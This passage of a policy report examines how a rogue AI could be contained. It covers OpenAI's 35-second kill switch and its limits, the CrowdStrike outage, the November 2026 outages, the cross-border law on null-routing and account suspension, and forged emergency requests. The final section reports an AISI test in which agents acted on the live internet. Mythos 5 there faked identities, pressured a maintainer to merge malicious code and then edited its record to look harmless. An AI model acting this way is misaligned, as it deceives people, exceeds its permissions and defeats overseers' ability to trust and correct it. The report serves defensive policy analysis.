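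This design does not depend on the job's own code obeying an order, which is sensible when the job might be the problem. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring system decides to order the stop, and in September that decision was the missing step. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many interventions were false alarms.

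Control Room covers only OpenAI's research computers. The company has separate tools for taking down the models it offers to the public. Neither can stop a model whose weights are on someone else's hardware, such as a copy of gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025 for anyone to download. Programs an agent has already installed on other machines would also keep running after a shutdown, although they could no longer get instructions from OpenAI's models.

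A rogue AI might send requests to another company's model. The model in the September incident had already reached an outside chatbot, and a stop order at OpenAI does not affect a competitor's service. Each developer would have to recognise and refuse the rogue AI's requests, so the first to identify it would need to tell the others. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft but no Chinese developers, announced an agreement on sharing information about threats.

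## What did the CrowdStrike outage show about responding everywhere at once?

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending them a faulty file. Members of Congress called it the largest IT outage in history. Recovery took more than a week, even though this was an easier emergency than a rogue AI would be. CrowdStrike knew the cause within hours, could supply the fix itself and had no opponent.

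### The outage by the clock

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches a computer for signs of an attack. The company sends it files with new descriptions of threats 10 to 12 times a day, which is faster than replacing the program. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a House subcommittee that the company used to send these files to all customers "in one session" (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). Customers could delay new versions of the program but not these files.

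| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the faulty file |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike withdraws it, 78 minutes later |
| 19 July, 15:30 | CISA publishes its first alert |
| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair |
| 25 July, 00:00 | More than 97% of Windows computers running Falcon are online |
| 30 July, 00:00 | About 99% are online |

The file reached only machines that were online during those 78 minutes. It was Friday afternoon in Sydney and the start of the working day in India, but just after midnight in New York. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run essential services. The Dutch airline KLM suspended operations (Fortune, 2024), and some American emergency call centres stopped working.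 Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike published no percentage for the first day. The later figures, from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), slightly overstate the recovery because they compare the number of computers online with the number a week earlier, and so include machines that never crashed. If half of the computers running Falcon had crashed, a figure of 97% would mean that about 6% of the crashed ones were still down. The 99% figure is close to normal, since the number of computers online varies by about 1% from week to week.

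### Why people had to repair the machines by hand

The faulty file made Falcon look for a 21st piece of data when the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a bug in the company's checking software let the file through. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error stops the whole computer, not just one program.

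When someone restarted the computer, Falcon read the same file and crashed the computer again, usually before it could download the corrected version. A technician therefore had to start Windows in a restricted mode, delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, the technician first needed that machine's 48-digit recovery key. CrowdStrike advised customers to plug computers into a wired network before restarting them, because a cable connects faster than Wi-Fi and the corrected file might arrive before the next crash.

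Technicians could not work on rented cloud machines in person. Engineers had to either detach each machine's virtual disk, attach it to a healthy machine, delete the faulty file and put the disk back, or restore a copy of the disk saved before 04:09.

CrowdStrike later offered a USB stick that deleted the file, and then a way for some machines to recover over the network. Meyers told the subcommittee that most of the recovery followed this automation, which came "within the next day or so", but his written statement, *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), dates it to 22 July, three days after the crash. Mike Ezell, a congressman from Mississippi, pointed out that workers in rural areas could have waited days for the right technician to reach them.

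### Joint action and parallel advice

Most of the joint work was between companies. CrowdStrike wrote the repair instructions and phoned customers around the clock. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and, with CrowdStrike's help, developed a faster repair for machines in its cloud. It also shared information with Amazon and Google, its main competitors in cloud computing, about what each was seeing and which repairs worked best.

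In the United States, CISA published *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) ten hours after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file. It then briefed more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies online (CISA, 2024). The MS-ISAC, which helps state and local governments share warnings, held an emergency call the same day. Nearly 4,000 people heard CrowdStrike's chief technology officer explain the problem, according to CIS's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*. CIS, which runs the MS-ISAC, says that requests for help to its operations centre had stopped by the evening. This suggests that people knew what to do, but it doesn't show that they had finished doing it.

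Other governments did much the same for their own countries. Britain held an emergency meeting of officials, and its National Cyber Security Centre said the outage was not an attack and warned of fraudulent emails about it. Australia convened its national crisis mechanism, with CrowdStrike taking part, and its cyber agency warned of websites offering fake repairs. Germany's federal cybersecurity office and India's national response team published guidance based on CrowdStrike's instructions. A response team in Cyprus republished CISA's alert word for word.

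Airlines and hospitals made their own decisions about what to stop. Good Morning America (2024) reported that Mass General Brigham in Boston cancelled all elective surgery that Friday and that the outage affected the US health secretary's operations centre. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, far more than its American competitors. Microsoft's lawyers later said that Delta had repeatedly turned down free help, so even a supplier with a remedy could not make a customer accept it.

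The cross-border effort was therefore mainly a few companies working together while governments passed on their advice. This was enough because the fault didn't spread between computers. A hospital in Boston could repair its machines on Friday and an airport in Berlin on Sunday without either affecting the other. If the fault had been a spreading program, the airport's unrepaired machines could have reinfected the hospital's, and the two would have needed to act together.

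### The hearing and a safer way to send updates

The House subcommittee questioned Meyers on 24 September 2024. Axios' *CrowdStrike heads to Capitol Hill in first hearing on global outage* (2024) noted that this was the only hearing on the outage Congress had scheduled. Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether the Cyber Safety Review Board, the government panel that had investigated Microsoft, should also examine the outage. Meyers said CrowdStrike would cooperate. The board never published a review, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. The public explanation of the cause therefore comes mostly from CrowdStrike, although the company hired two outside firms to examine its software and procedures.

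CrowdStrike has since changed how it sends the files. It tests each one on its own computers first, then sends it to customers who have volunteered to receive files early, and only then to everyone else. Customers can postpone the files on important machines or refuse them. Congressman Troy Carter asked whether CrowdStrike could overrule those choices to push out an urgent update, and Meyers said it could not.

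This makes a second outage of the same kind much less likely, but it would also slow down an emergency defence. If CrowdStrike learned how to recognise a rogue AI, a machine set to receive files 12 hours late would stay unprotected for those 12 hours while the program spread. Meyers acknowledged that customers who delay a file go without the latest information about threats. But sending a hurried file to everyone at once would carry the same risk that led to the July 2024 outage.

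### How a rogue AI would differ

CrowdStrike could identify the cause quickly because it had sent the file itself and had a record of when. The developer of a rogue AI might have no such record. The number of machines needing repair also stopped growing at 05:27, whereas a program that copied itself would keep adding to that number while responders worked.

With a rogue AI, there would probably be no single supplier with a fix. CrowdStrike's Falcon was the same product everywhere, so one set of repair instructions worked worldwide. A rogue AI might run on rented servers, office computers and television boxes, which have different makers and need different repairs. Many owners of television boxes would not know that their boxes needed repair, whereas CrowdStrike's customers were mostly organisations with technical staff and a strong reason to act.

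The faulty file also stayed where it was and did nothing to prevent its removal, whereas a rogue AI might interfere with the response. Criminals gave a mild example of such interference in 2024. Within a day, CrowdStrike was warning its Latin American customers about malicious files disguised as a repair. Within days, criminals were also circulating a fake recovery manual that installed data-stealing software. Customers who urgently needed instructions had to work out which ones were real.

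In other respects the outage makes containment look harder than it might be. Getting crashed computers working again was the slow part, but containment only requires infected ones to stop. A machine running a rogue AI is on and usually online, so its antivirus software can still receive an instruction to kill the program, which a crashed machine could not. The outage also shows how fast one company can stop computers. CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million of them worldwide with a file it withdrew after 78 minutes. But a rogue AI renting its own servers would have no reason to install CrowdStrike's software.

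It could also be unclear who should lead the response. Meyers told the subcommittee that in July 2024 CrowdStrike's job was to keep the government informed, but that in an attack the company would support the government. In the first hours of a rogue AI incident, responders might not know which arrangement applied.

### The November 2026 outages

In July 2024 a single fault at CrowdStrike caused failures worldwide. In November 2026 the United States had a series of failures that looked connected, but investigators kept finding separate faults.

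Microsoft's email and chat services failed for nearly 24 hours from 12 November. A hidden software bug had stopped more than 80% of the servers that receive users' connections from responding, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026). The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off nationwide for nearly five hours. On 16 November a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, slowed transactions there and at other banks that deal with it. United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency's internal network also had failures that week.

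The FAA outage was the most serious. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) reports that airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights. The investigation has concentrated on a router that the contractor L3Harris installed at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy said the installation overloaded the government's communications system with about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Aircraft communications and radar feeds became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control flights between airports. Investigators had not yet established why installing one router did this, and its manufacturer said the equipment was working as configured.

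On the evening of 16 November, homeland security secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a technology expert, whom he would not name, suspected "SI", or superintelligence. The expert's theory was that AI programs that could rewrite code were fixing faults in older systems and triggering further changes those systems could not handle. Mullin said this "kind of makes sense" but offered no technical evidence. He also said he was 98% certain there had been no cyberattack and that the incidents were unrelated.

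Taken literally, the expert was describing careless use of AI tools, not an AI outside human control, but news coverage soon blurred the distinction. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) presented a suggestion that Mullin had passed on as his own conclusion. Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026) called the theory "especially convincing" because the FAA had greatly expanded an AI program for managing air traffic three days before the ground stop. Outlook India reports that the program had no link to the failure.

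Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought it very unlikely that a common agent caused the failures but said that nobody could rule it out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). T.J. Marlin, who runs the security company Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable". He has a point about the large failures, but the list grew partly because people were looking for more. United's delay of about 90 minutes and an hour's interruption to the National Weather Service's website would not normally have been reported together in the national news.

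The outages could also have had a common cause other than an attacker. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the many organisations that were patching and upgrading old systems. Senator Mark Warner said AI was adding to the pressure by finding software flaws so quickly that companies had to patch them all at once. If he is right, AI contributed to the outages, but shutting down a rogue AI would not have prevented any of them.

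### How an early diagnosis can go wrong

Mullin gave three reasons for thinking there had been no attack: nobody had claimed responsibility, officials saw no suspicious traffic, and they found no traces of intruders entering or leaving. These are sensible tests for criminals or activists seeking publicity, but they are weaker against a rogue AI, which would have no obvious reason to claim responsibility and could hide its messages in ordinary encrypted traffic. An AI's part in an incident can also go unrecognised at first, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not publicly connect it with its own agents until 21 July, IBTimes UK reports.

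False alarms are likely to be much more common than missed cases because ordinary faults are so common. Suppose, for illustration, that a rogue AI caused one in every thousand large outages, and that a quick test recognised 95% of the real cases but wrongly flagged 5% of the ordinary faults. In a thousand outages, the test would raise about 51 alarms, about 50 of them false.

A false alarm could do damage if officials acted on it. If the US government had believed the superintelligence theory on 16 November, it might have ordered companies to switch off AI tools or disconnect networks while engineers were still repairing the original faults. The FAA needed someone to find out what a router in Arkansas was doing, and cutting off a cloud company would have made that harder.

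## Can a carrier or cloud lawfully act on a foreign government's request?

A carrier or cloud provider can usually act on a foreign government's request, but at its own risk. A government can enforce its orders only on its own territory unless another state lets it do more, a rule the Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case in 1927. Complying with a foreign government's request is therefore voluntary, however official the request looks. The company needs authority under its contracts and its own country's law, and a third country's law may determine who is liable if something goes wrong.

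Suppose country A discovers a rogue AI running on machines in country B. It asks a carrier there to null-route 400 addresses and a cloud company to suspend 30 accounts. The AI opened 28 of the accounts under false names and broke into the other two with a stolen password. Those two belong to a hospital in country C, which still uses them for patient records. Assume both companies are satisfied that the request is genuine, though confirming this may be difficult in practice.

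### What a company risks by refusing

If neither company has staff, property or customers in A, A can do little to punish a refusal. Large companies are seldom in that position. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered carriers to block the social network X. Starlink, an American satellite carrier, at first refused. Elon Musk controls both X and Starlink. The judge had already frozen Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts, and the company complied within days.

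Refusing can also expose the cloud company to liability in B. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting company isn't liable for its customers' illegal activity if it doesn't know about that activity. Once it knows, it must act quickly or lose that protection. A list of accounts from A, with evidence, might give the cloud company that knowledge, but a vague warning probably would not. Even if the company lost its protection, victims would still need a claim under national law. The carrier's protection does not depend on what it knows, because it only transmits traffic.

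American law is more lenient. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share warnings about threats, but receiving a warning creates no duty to act on it, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024).

Both companies would be safest if B's government turned A's request into an order of its own. In the EU, NIS2 would probably allow this for the cloud company, and perhaps for the carrier. If B's government is slow to answer, the companies have to decide for themselves whether to act on the request.

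### What a company risks by cutting off service

The cloud company's contracts give it most of the authority it needs. Standard cloud terms let the provider suspend an account that endangers its systems or other people, so suspending the 28 false accounts carries little legal risk. The terms usually cover hijacked accounts too, and they limit the damages the hospital can recover, often to what it paid the provider over the previous year. The carrier probably has no contract with the hospital, so it cannot rely on that limit.

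Contract limits also don't bind a patient who is harmed because doctors cannot open a record, since the patient never agreed to them. The patient could sue for negligence. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, so companies in B might have to meet C's standard of care. A judge would probably ask whether the companies checked the list, phoned the hospital and restored service quickly. The judge might also ask whether they could have taken a narrower step. Here, the cloud company could revoke the stolen password and stop only the machines that the AI had started.

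Even between companies, a contract may give less protection than it seems to. CrowdStrike argued that its contract capped what Delta could claim for the July 2024 outage. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass anyway.

A carrier that sells internet access in the EU also has to comply with the Open Internet Regulation (2015/2120), which requires it to treat all traffic equally. Article 3(3) allows blocking for only three purposes:

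- to comply with EU or national law that binds the carrier, including court orders;
- to preserve the security of the network, the services on it and users' equipment;
- to prevent or relieve congestion.

BEREC, the body of EU telecoms regulators, reads these exceptions strictly in its 2020 guidelines. A's request does not fit the first exception, because the carrier is not subject to A's law. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU, but its version, *Safeguarding of open internet access*, limits the first exception to national legislation and measures under it.

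The security exception is more promising. BEREC's examples of lawful measures include blocking addresses that are attacking someone or that clearly belong to a botnet. Carriers may also rely on blocking lists from recognised security organisations. A warning from A's national CSIRT would plausibly count, though BEREC does not mention foreign governments. Blocking an address where a copy of the AI runs without attacking anyone is harder to justify, because the carrier would have to argue that the copy threatens users' equipment before it has touched any.

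Regulators can ask the carrier to justify its actions afterwards. *Guideline on assessing security measures in the context of Article 3(3)* (Vytogiannni and Dekker, 2018), written for ENISA, suggests that they weigh the size of the risk, how far the measure reduces it, whether the measure is proportionate, and whether it follows good industry practice. Null-routing an address that the hospital shares with hundreds of other customers would be hard to justify as proportionate. The guideline also warns that a measure which made sense in the middle of a large attack may be disproportionate later, so the carrier needs somebody to review its blocks and lift them when they are no longer justified.

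The regulation doesn't govern a cloud company's decision to suspend accounts, because renting out computers is not an internet access service. It covers the DNS servers that a carrier provides to its customers by default, so a carrier that sinkholes a name on those servers needs one of the same exceptions. The European Commission has proposed moving parts of the regulation into a new Digital Networks Act. This was still a proposal on 2 December 2026, according to Matheson's *Digital Networks Act* (2026).

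Criminal law is a smaller danger if the companies act only on their own equipment. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, one of several tools for prosecuting computer crime (Berris, 2023, *Cybercrime and the Law*). It punishes people who intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and making a system unavailable can count as damage. A contract that allows suspension supplies the authorisation. But if A asked the cloud company to send a deletion program to machines outside its network, the company would need the owners' consent. The statute exempts authorised work by American police and intelligence agencies, but not work for a foreign government.

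German law goes further and makes it a crime for a telecoms employee to suppress a message without authority. In 2005 a court in Karlsruhe held that this could apply to a university that had blocked a former employee's email, although it accepted that stopping a virus might justify such blocking. An engineer who null-routes the hospital at a foreign official's request would therefore want that kind of justification in writing.

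### How far the American liability shield reaches

If B is the United States, the 2015 Act helps both companies, though less with the step that A most wants. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company run defensive measures on its own systems, or on another party's with written consent. The definition in the U.S. Code (2024) excludes measures that destroy other people's systems, make them unusable or substantially harm them. The fuller text on the Cyber Policy Portal also excludes measures that do this to information stored on those systems. Null-routing on the carrier's own routers probably qualifies. Suspending the hospital's accounts might not if it made the patient records unusable, and the cloud company would then have to rely on its contract.

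The Act's immunity from lawsuits is narrower, covering monitoring and the sharing or receipt of threat information but not the defensive measures themselves. It also doesn't cover a company that tells A's government what it has found, because the Act excludes foreign governments from the parties with which companies may share. The companies could instead tell CISA and leave it to inform A. The Act's antitrust exemption allows the carrier and the cloud company to exchange information and help each other mitigate a threat.

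Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act may protect the blocking better, because it shields providers that restrict objectionable material in good faith. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied it to Kaspersky, which the adware company Zango had sued for blocking its software. In 2019 the same court declined to protect a security company accused of blocking a rival's product to harm that rival. A court in C would not have to apply Section 230.

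Congress has let the 2015 Act lapse twice. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed until President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February, which ran to 30 September, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). A stopgap funding bill extended it into December, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). It now expires on 11 December 2026.

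A longer renewal is stuck in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries are asking for protection through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would provide it, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version when MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* appeared in November.

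During a lapse, companies can still share information, but without the Act's protection. Mayer Brown (2025) noted that information shared before the expiry stays protected. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, the February renewal applied retroactively from the first expiry date, so it covered the gap, but a company lawyer who had to decide during the gap couldn't have known that it would.

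### Handing over data

Country A will probably also want to know who paid for the accounts and which machines they contacted. Separate laws govern that request, so the cloud company may be free to stop a machine at once but still need legal advice before telling A what was on it.

If B is the United States, the Stored Communications Act normally forbids providers to disclose what customers store or send. An emergency exception lets a provider disclose the contents to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The Act defines that term as American federal, state and local bodies, so the provider could give the hospital's files to the FBI but not directly to A. It may give A other records, such as the name on an account and the times of its connections. The emergency exception might not apply to an AI that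 has not threatened anyone's life.

Agreements under the CLOUD Act of 2018 let American providers answer a partner country's orders for data in investigations of serious crime without going through an American court. Britain's agreement has been in force since 2022 and Australia's since 2024. The orders may not target Americans. The agreements only remove the American prohibition on disclosure, so any duty to comply comes from the partner country's law. A country without an agreement must generally use the much slower process of legal assistance between governments to get the contents of communications.

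The EU has gone furthest. Its e-Evidence Regulation has applied in every member state except Denmark since 18 August 2026. A judicial authority in one state can send an order straight to a provider in another, and it does not matter where the provider stores the data, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026). If A and B are both in the EU, the order is binding, and a company that ignores it risks a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. There are two kinds of order:

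- A production order requires the company to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency, under the provisions that Baker McKenzie's *European criminal law enforcement is stepping up* (2026) sets out. An emergency means an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or to infrastructure on which lives depend.
- A preservation order requires it to keep the data for 60 days, and the authority can add 30 more, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*.

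The regulation covers cloud services and the companies that assign domain names and IP addresses (CADE, *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules*), so A could use it to find out who is behind many of the addresses on its list. But it applies only to criminal proceedings (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*, 2026), so A would have to open a criminal investigation, presumably against persons unknown. The regulation also covers only stored data, not live interception (A&L Goodbody). It gives A no power to have a machine switched off.

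Many governments were not ready for the e-Evidence framework. ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* reports that in March 2026 the Commission began proceedings against 22 member states that had not reported writing the accompanying directive fully into national law. Providers' duties still started on time, although many states lacked the authorities and procedures the system depends on, as Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching* had warned. Eight hours is fast for legal cooperation, but a program whose copies doubled every hour would multiply 256-fold in that time. One that doubled every two days would grow by about 12%.

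If B is in the EU and A is not, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to any personal data that leaves the EU. Under Article 48, a foreign order alone does not justify the transfer. The company could still rely on an exception for important reasons of public interest, and the regulation's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process data. Sending a short list of attacking addresses would be fairly easy to justify, but sending the hospital's files would be harder because health data has extra protection.

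China is the strictest of these jurisdictions. Article 36 of its Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. A company that does so can be fined up to five million yuan (about $700,000) and lose its licence in serious cases. The article doesn't mention cutting off service, so a Chinese cloud company could in theory suspend the 30 accounts and tell A nothing about them, leaving A to guess from outside whether the copies had stopped.

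### Whether a state could act on foreign machines itself

If the companies refuse, A's own agencies might break into the machines in B and delete the copies. Many governments think this could violate B's sovereignty. Britain has said since 2018 that the principle of sovereignty creates no separate rule against such intrusions, but it still regards some of them as unlawful intervention. Action by the companies themselves is normally private conduct and breaks no rule between states. But if they acted on A's instructions or under its control, C could attribute the damage to its hospital to A under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of them as established law.

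B has duties too. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships in its waters, because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court declared that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. This duty, known as due diligence, requires a state to make a reasonable effort, but not to succeed. After A's warning, B could no longer claim ignorance and would be expected to take whatever steps were feasible, such as ordering the cloud company to act. Governments disagree over whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. Under voluntary norms agreed at the UN, states should respond to requests to stop malicious activity from their territory against another state's critical infrastructure.

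If B breached a binding duty, A could take countermeasures. These are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, but they must be proportionate, stop short of force, and aim to make B comply. Before acting, A must normally call on B to stop and must offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Countermeasures are poorly suited to a rogue AI because there may be no state behind the program and B may have done nothing wrong. They also would not excuse harm to C, which did not commit the breach.

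Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act even when there is no wrongdoer, but only if several conditions hold.

1. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The Commission's commentary rules out the plea if another lawful way exists, even a costlier or less convenient one. If B's officials answer the phone and are willing to act, A has no case. It has a better one if nobody answers while the copies multiply.
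2. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which A owes the obligation, or of the international community. Deleting the AI from the 28 false accounts would probably pass. Disabling the hospital's records might not, and cutting B off from the internet almost certainly would fail.
3. The state must not have contributed to the situation. If a company in A built the AI and A's regulators ignored warnings about it, other governments would say that A had. The country best placed to recognise the program could therefore have the weakest plea.

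The closest precedent is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that ran aground on the high seas off Cornwall in March 1967. After attempts to salvage it failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. According to the Commission's commentary, no state protested. But the machines in the example are on B's territory, where an intrusion is harder to excuse than on the high seas.

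Courts have been strict about pleas of necessity. Hungary made one to justify abandoning a dam project on the Danube, citing environmental dangers. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that international law allows the plea but rejected Hungary's, partly because the dangers were too uncertain and not imminent. A government acting on a forecast of what a rogue AI might do next would face the same objection.

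Necessity could excuse a narrow intrusion into machines in a country that does not respond, if the danger were already evident. The intruding state might still have to pay for the damage. Only states can invoke necessity, so it would not protect the carrier or the cloud company from a lawsuit by the hospital.

### Proposed remedies and the objections to them

A safe harbour would protect companies that act in good faith on a verified emergency request. Some health and aviation rules already grant this kind of immunity. It would remove much of the fear that makes company lawyers hesitate, but C's courts would not have to honour an immunity granted by B's parliament. It would leave the hospital and its patients to bear the loss, and give the companies less reason to check the list. A government could also abuse it by describing a dissident's website as part of a rogue AI. Limiting the protection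 to narrow, reversible steps that expire within a day or two would meet some of these objections.

An indemnity would make the requesting government pay for its mistakes, which is fairer to the hospital and would make the government check its list more carefully. But the bill could be enormous, as the losses from the CrowdStrike outage suggest. State immunity could make A's promise hard to enforce abroad, and an indemnity would not protect an engineer from criminal charges. Companies would also have more reason to trust a promise from a rich country than from a poor one.

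Mutual recognition would make A's order binding in B without a new decision by B's authorities. The e-Evidence Regulation does this for data, and the EU already does something similar for removing content. Since June 2022, an authority in one member state has been able to order a hosting company in another to remove terrorist content within one hour. This is the best evidence that states can agree on binding cross-border orders that must be obeyed within hours.

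The EU's members share a court and a charter of rights, and their governments have reason to trust each other's judges, but the e-Evidence Regulation still took more than eight years from proposal to application. The United States and China would find it far harder to accept each other's orders. A mistaken order to contain an AI could also do more harm than a mistaken order to remove content. After a removal order, the authority in the hosting company's own country has 72 hours to review it and can overturn it if it seriously breaks the rules. A wrongly deleted video can be restored after that review, but 72 hours is far too long for a hospital to wait if a mistaken order has cut off access to its patients' records.

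## How would a recipient know that an emergency order is genuine?

A carrier with clear legal authority to null-route 400 addresses must still decide whether the government named on the order really sent it. The closest documented parallel is forged police requests for customer data, which have fooled some of the largest technology companies since 2021. Those requests also come from a stranger who claims that lives depend on an immediate answer.

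### Forged emergency data requests

Forgers exploit the emergency exception in American law that lets a company disclose data without the usual warrant or subpoena. Any police force can request data under this exception, as the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) explains.

This shortcut leaves the decision to a company employee, without the review by a judge that would catch many impostors. The employee usually cannot recognise the sender, because the United States has about 18,000 police agencies with no common format for email addresses, according to Jacobs's *Hackers are pretending to be cops*. Most employees comply, because refusing a real request could lead to a death, which is worse than exposing a customer's details to an impostor.

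Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers* (2022), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, cites three unnamed people who said that both companies gave impostors customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in mid-2021. Investigators believe that the hackers sent their requests from hijacked police email accounts in several countries. Discord, a chat service, confirmed that it had also fulfilled a forged request. It had verified that the request came from a genuine police account, but a criminal was using the account.

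Companies were granting most emergency requests at the time. Apple supplied data for 93% of the 1,162 it received in the second half of 2020, and Meta supplied some data for 77% of 21,700 in the first half of 2021. Most of these requests were presumably genuine, so the figures do not measure how often the companies were fooled. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B told Bloomberg that company employees who responded quickly to such requests had quietly saved lives many times.

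KrebsOnSecurity found that a 14-year-old in Britain was selling forged emergency data requests by April 2021. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) reported that more criminals were advertising the method and selling access to US and foreign government email accounts. Some forgers claimed that a person would die unless the company answered immediately. The FBI warned that criminals use this urgency to "shortcut the necessary analysis" of a request. PayPal nevertheless rejected a forged request that cited a child-trafficking investigation and a treaty on legal assistance between countries.

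Kodex, a company that screens police requests for technology firms, told KrebsOnSecurity (2024) that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it handled in a year (about 30%) had failed a second check. Some of the 485 may have been genuine requests from officials who could not complete the check, and Kodex has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is large.

The method still worked after the FBI's warning. Jacobs, summarising a *Wired* investigation, reports that the cable company Charter gave a New York gamer's name, home address and phone numbers to someone posing as a Florida police officer within minutes. In June 2025 a judge in Brooklyn sentenced Sagar Singh to 27 months in prison, days after his accomplice Nicholas Ceraolo received 25 months. According to *Two Men Sentenced to Prison for Aggravated Identity Theft* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York), they used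 a police officer's stolen password to enter a federal database, and investigators said they had also impersonated police and faked life-threatening situations to get personal information.

Simple checks would have stopped some impostors. Verizon gave a woman's address and phone logs to a stalker posing as a policeman, who then drove to an address with a knife, according to 404 Media's *Verizon Gave Her Data to a Stalker*. The digital rights group EFF points out that he named an officer who did not exist and wrote from an ordinary email account. Anton Iagounov got nothing when he sent forged search warrants, some marked as emergencies, to American courts and the Capitol Police in July 2022. He claimed to be a NASA agent, and the staff who dealt with the warrants referred them to NASA, Carson Now reports.

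### What a forged containment order could do

A forged data request exposes the person whose details the company hands over, but a forged containment order could cut off a hospital, the forger's commercial rival or the team handling the real emergency. If the same order reached twenty carriers, the damage would begin on twenty networks within minutes. A forged message that the emergency was over could be just as harmful, because tired engineers with angry customers would be glad to lift their blocks.

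Criminals appear to be moving from stealing data to forging orders. Matt Donahue, the former FBI agent who founded Kodex, told KrebsOnSecurity that prospective customers feared forged requests to freeze bank or cryptocurrency accounts. He said a freeze request can help an impostor win trust because the recipient doesn't have to disclose any information, and the impostor can later ask to seize the money.

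A forged containment order is less dangerous than a forged request for data in that it is easier to notice and reverse. Nobody can take back leaked data, and the victim may not learn of the leak for months. A hospital that loses its connection will complain quickly if it can still reach the carrier, and an engineer can lift a null-route in minutes. Orders that expire unless the sender renews them would limit the damage further.

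### What AI agents did in 2026

A rogue AI would have a reason to forge emergency orders, and in two incidents in July 2026, AI agents made false claims to people outside their tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models 122 times on simulated break-ins. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

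In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. The maintainer refused. After a public challenge, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, though AISI cannot say how far it recognised that these were real people and not part of the test.

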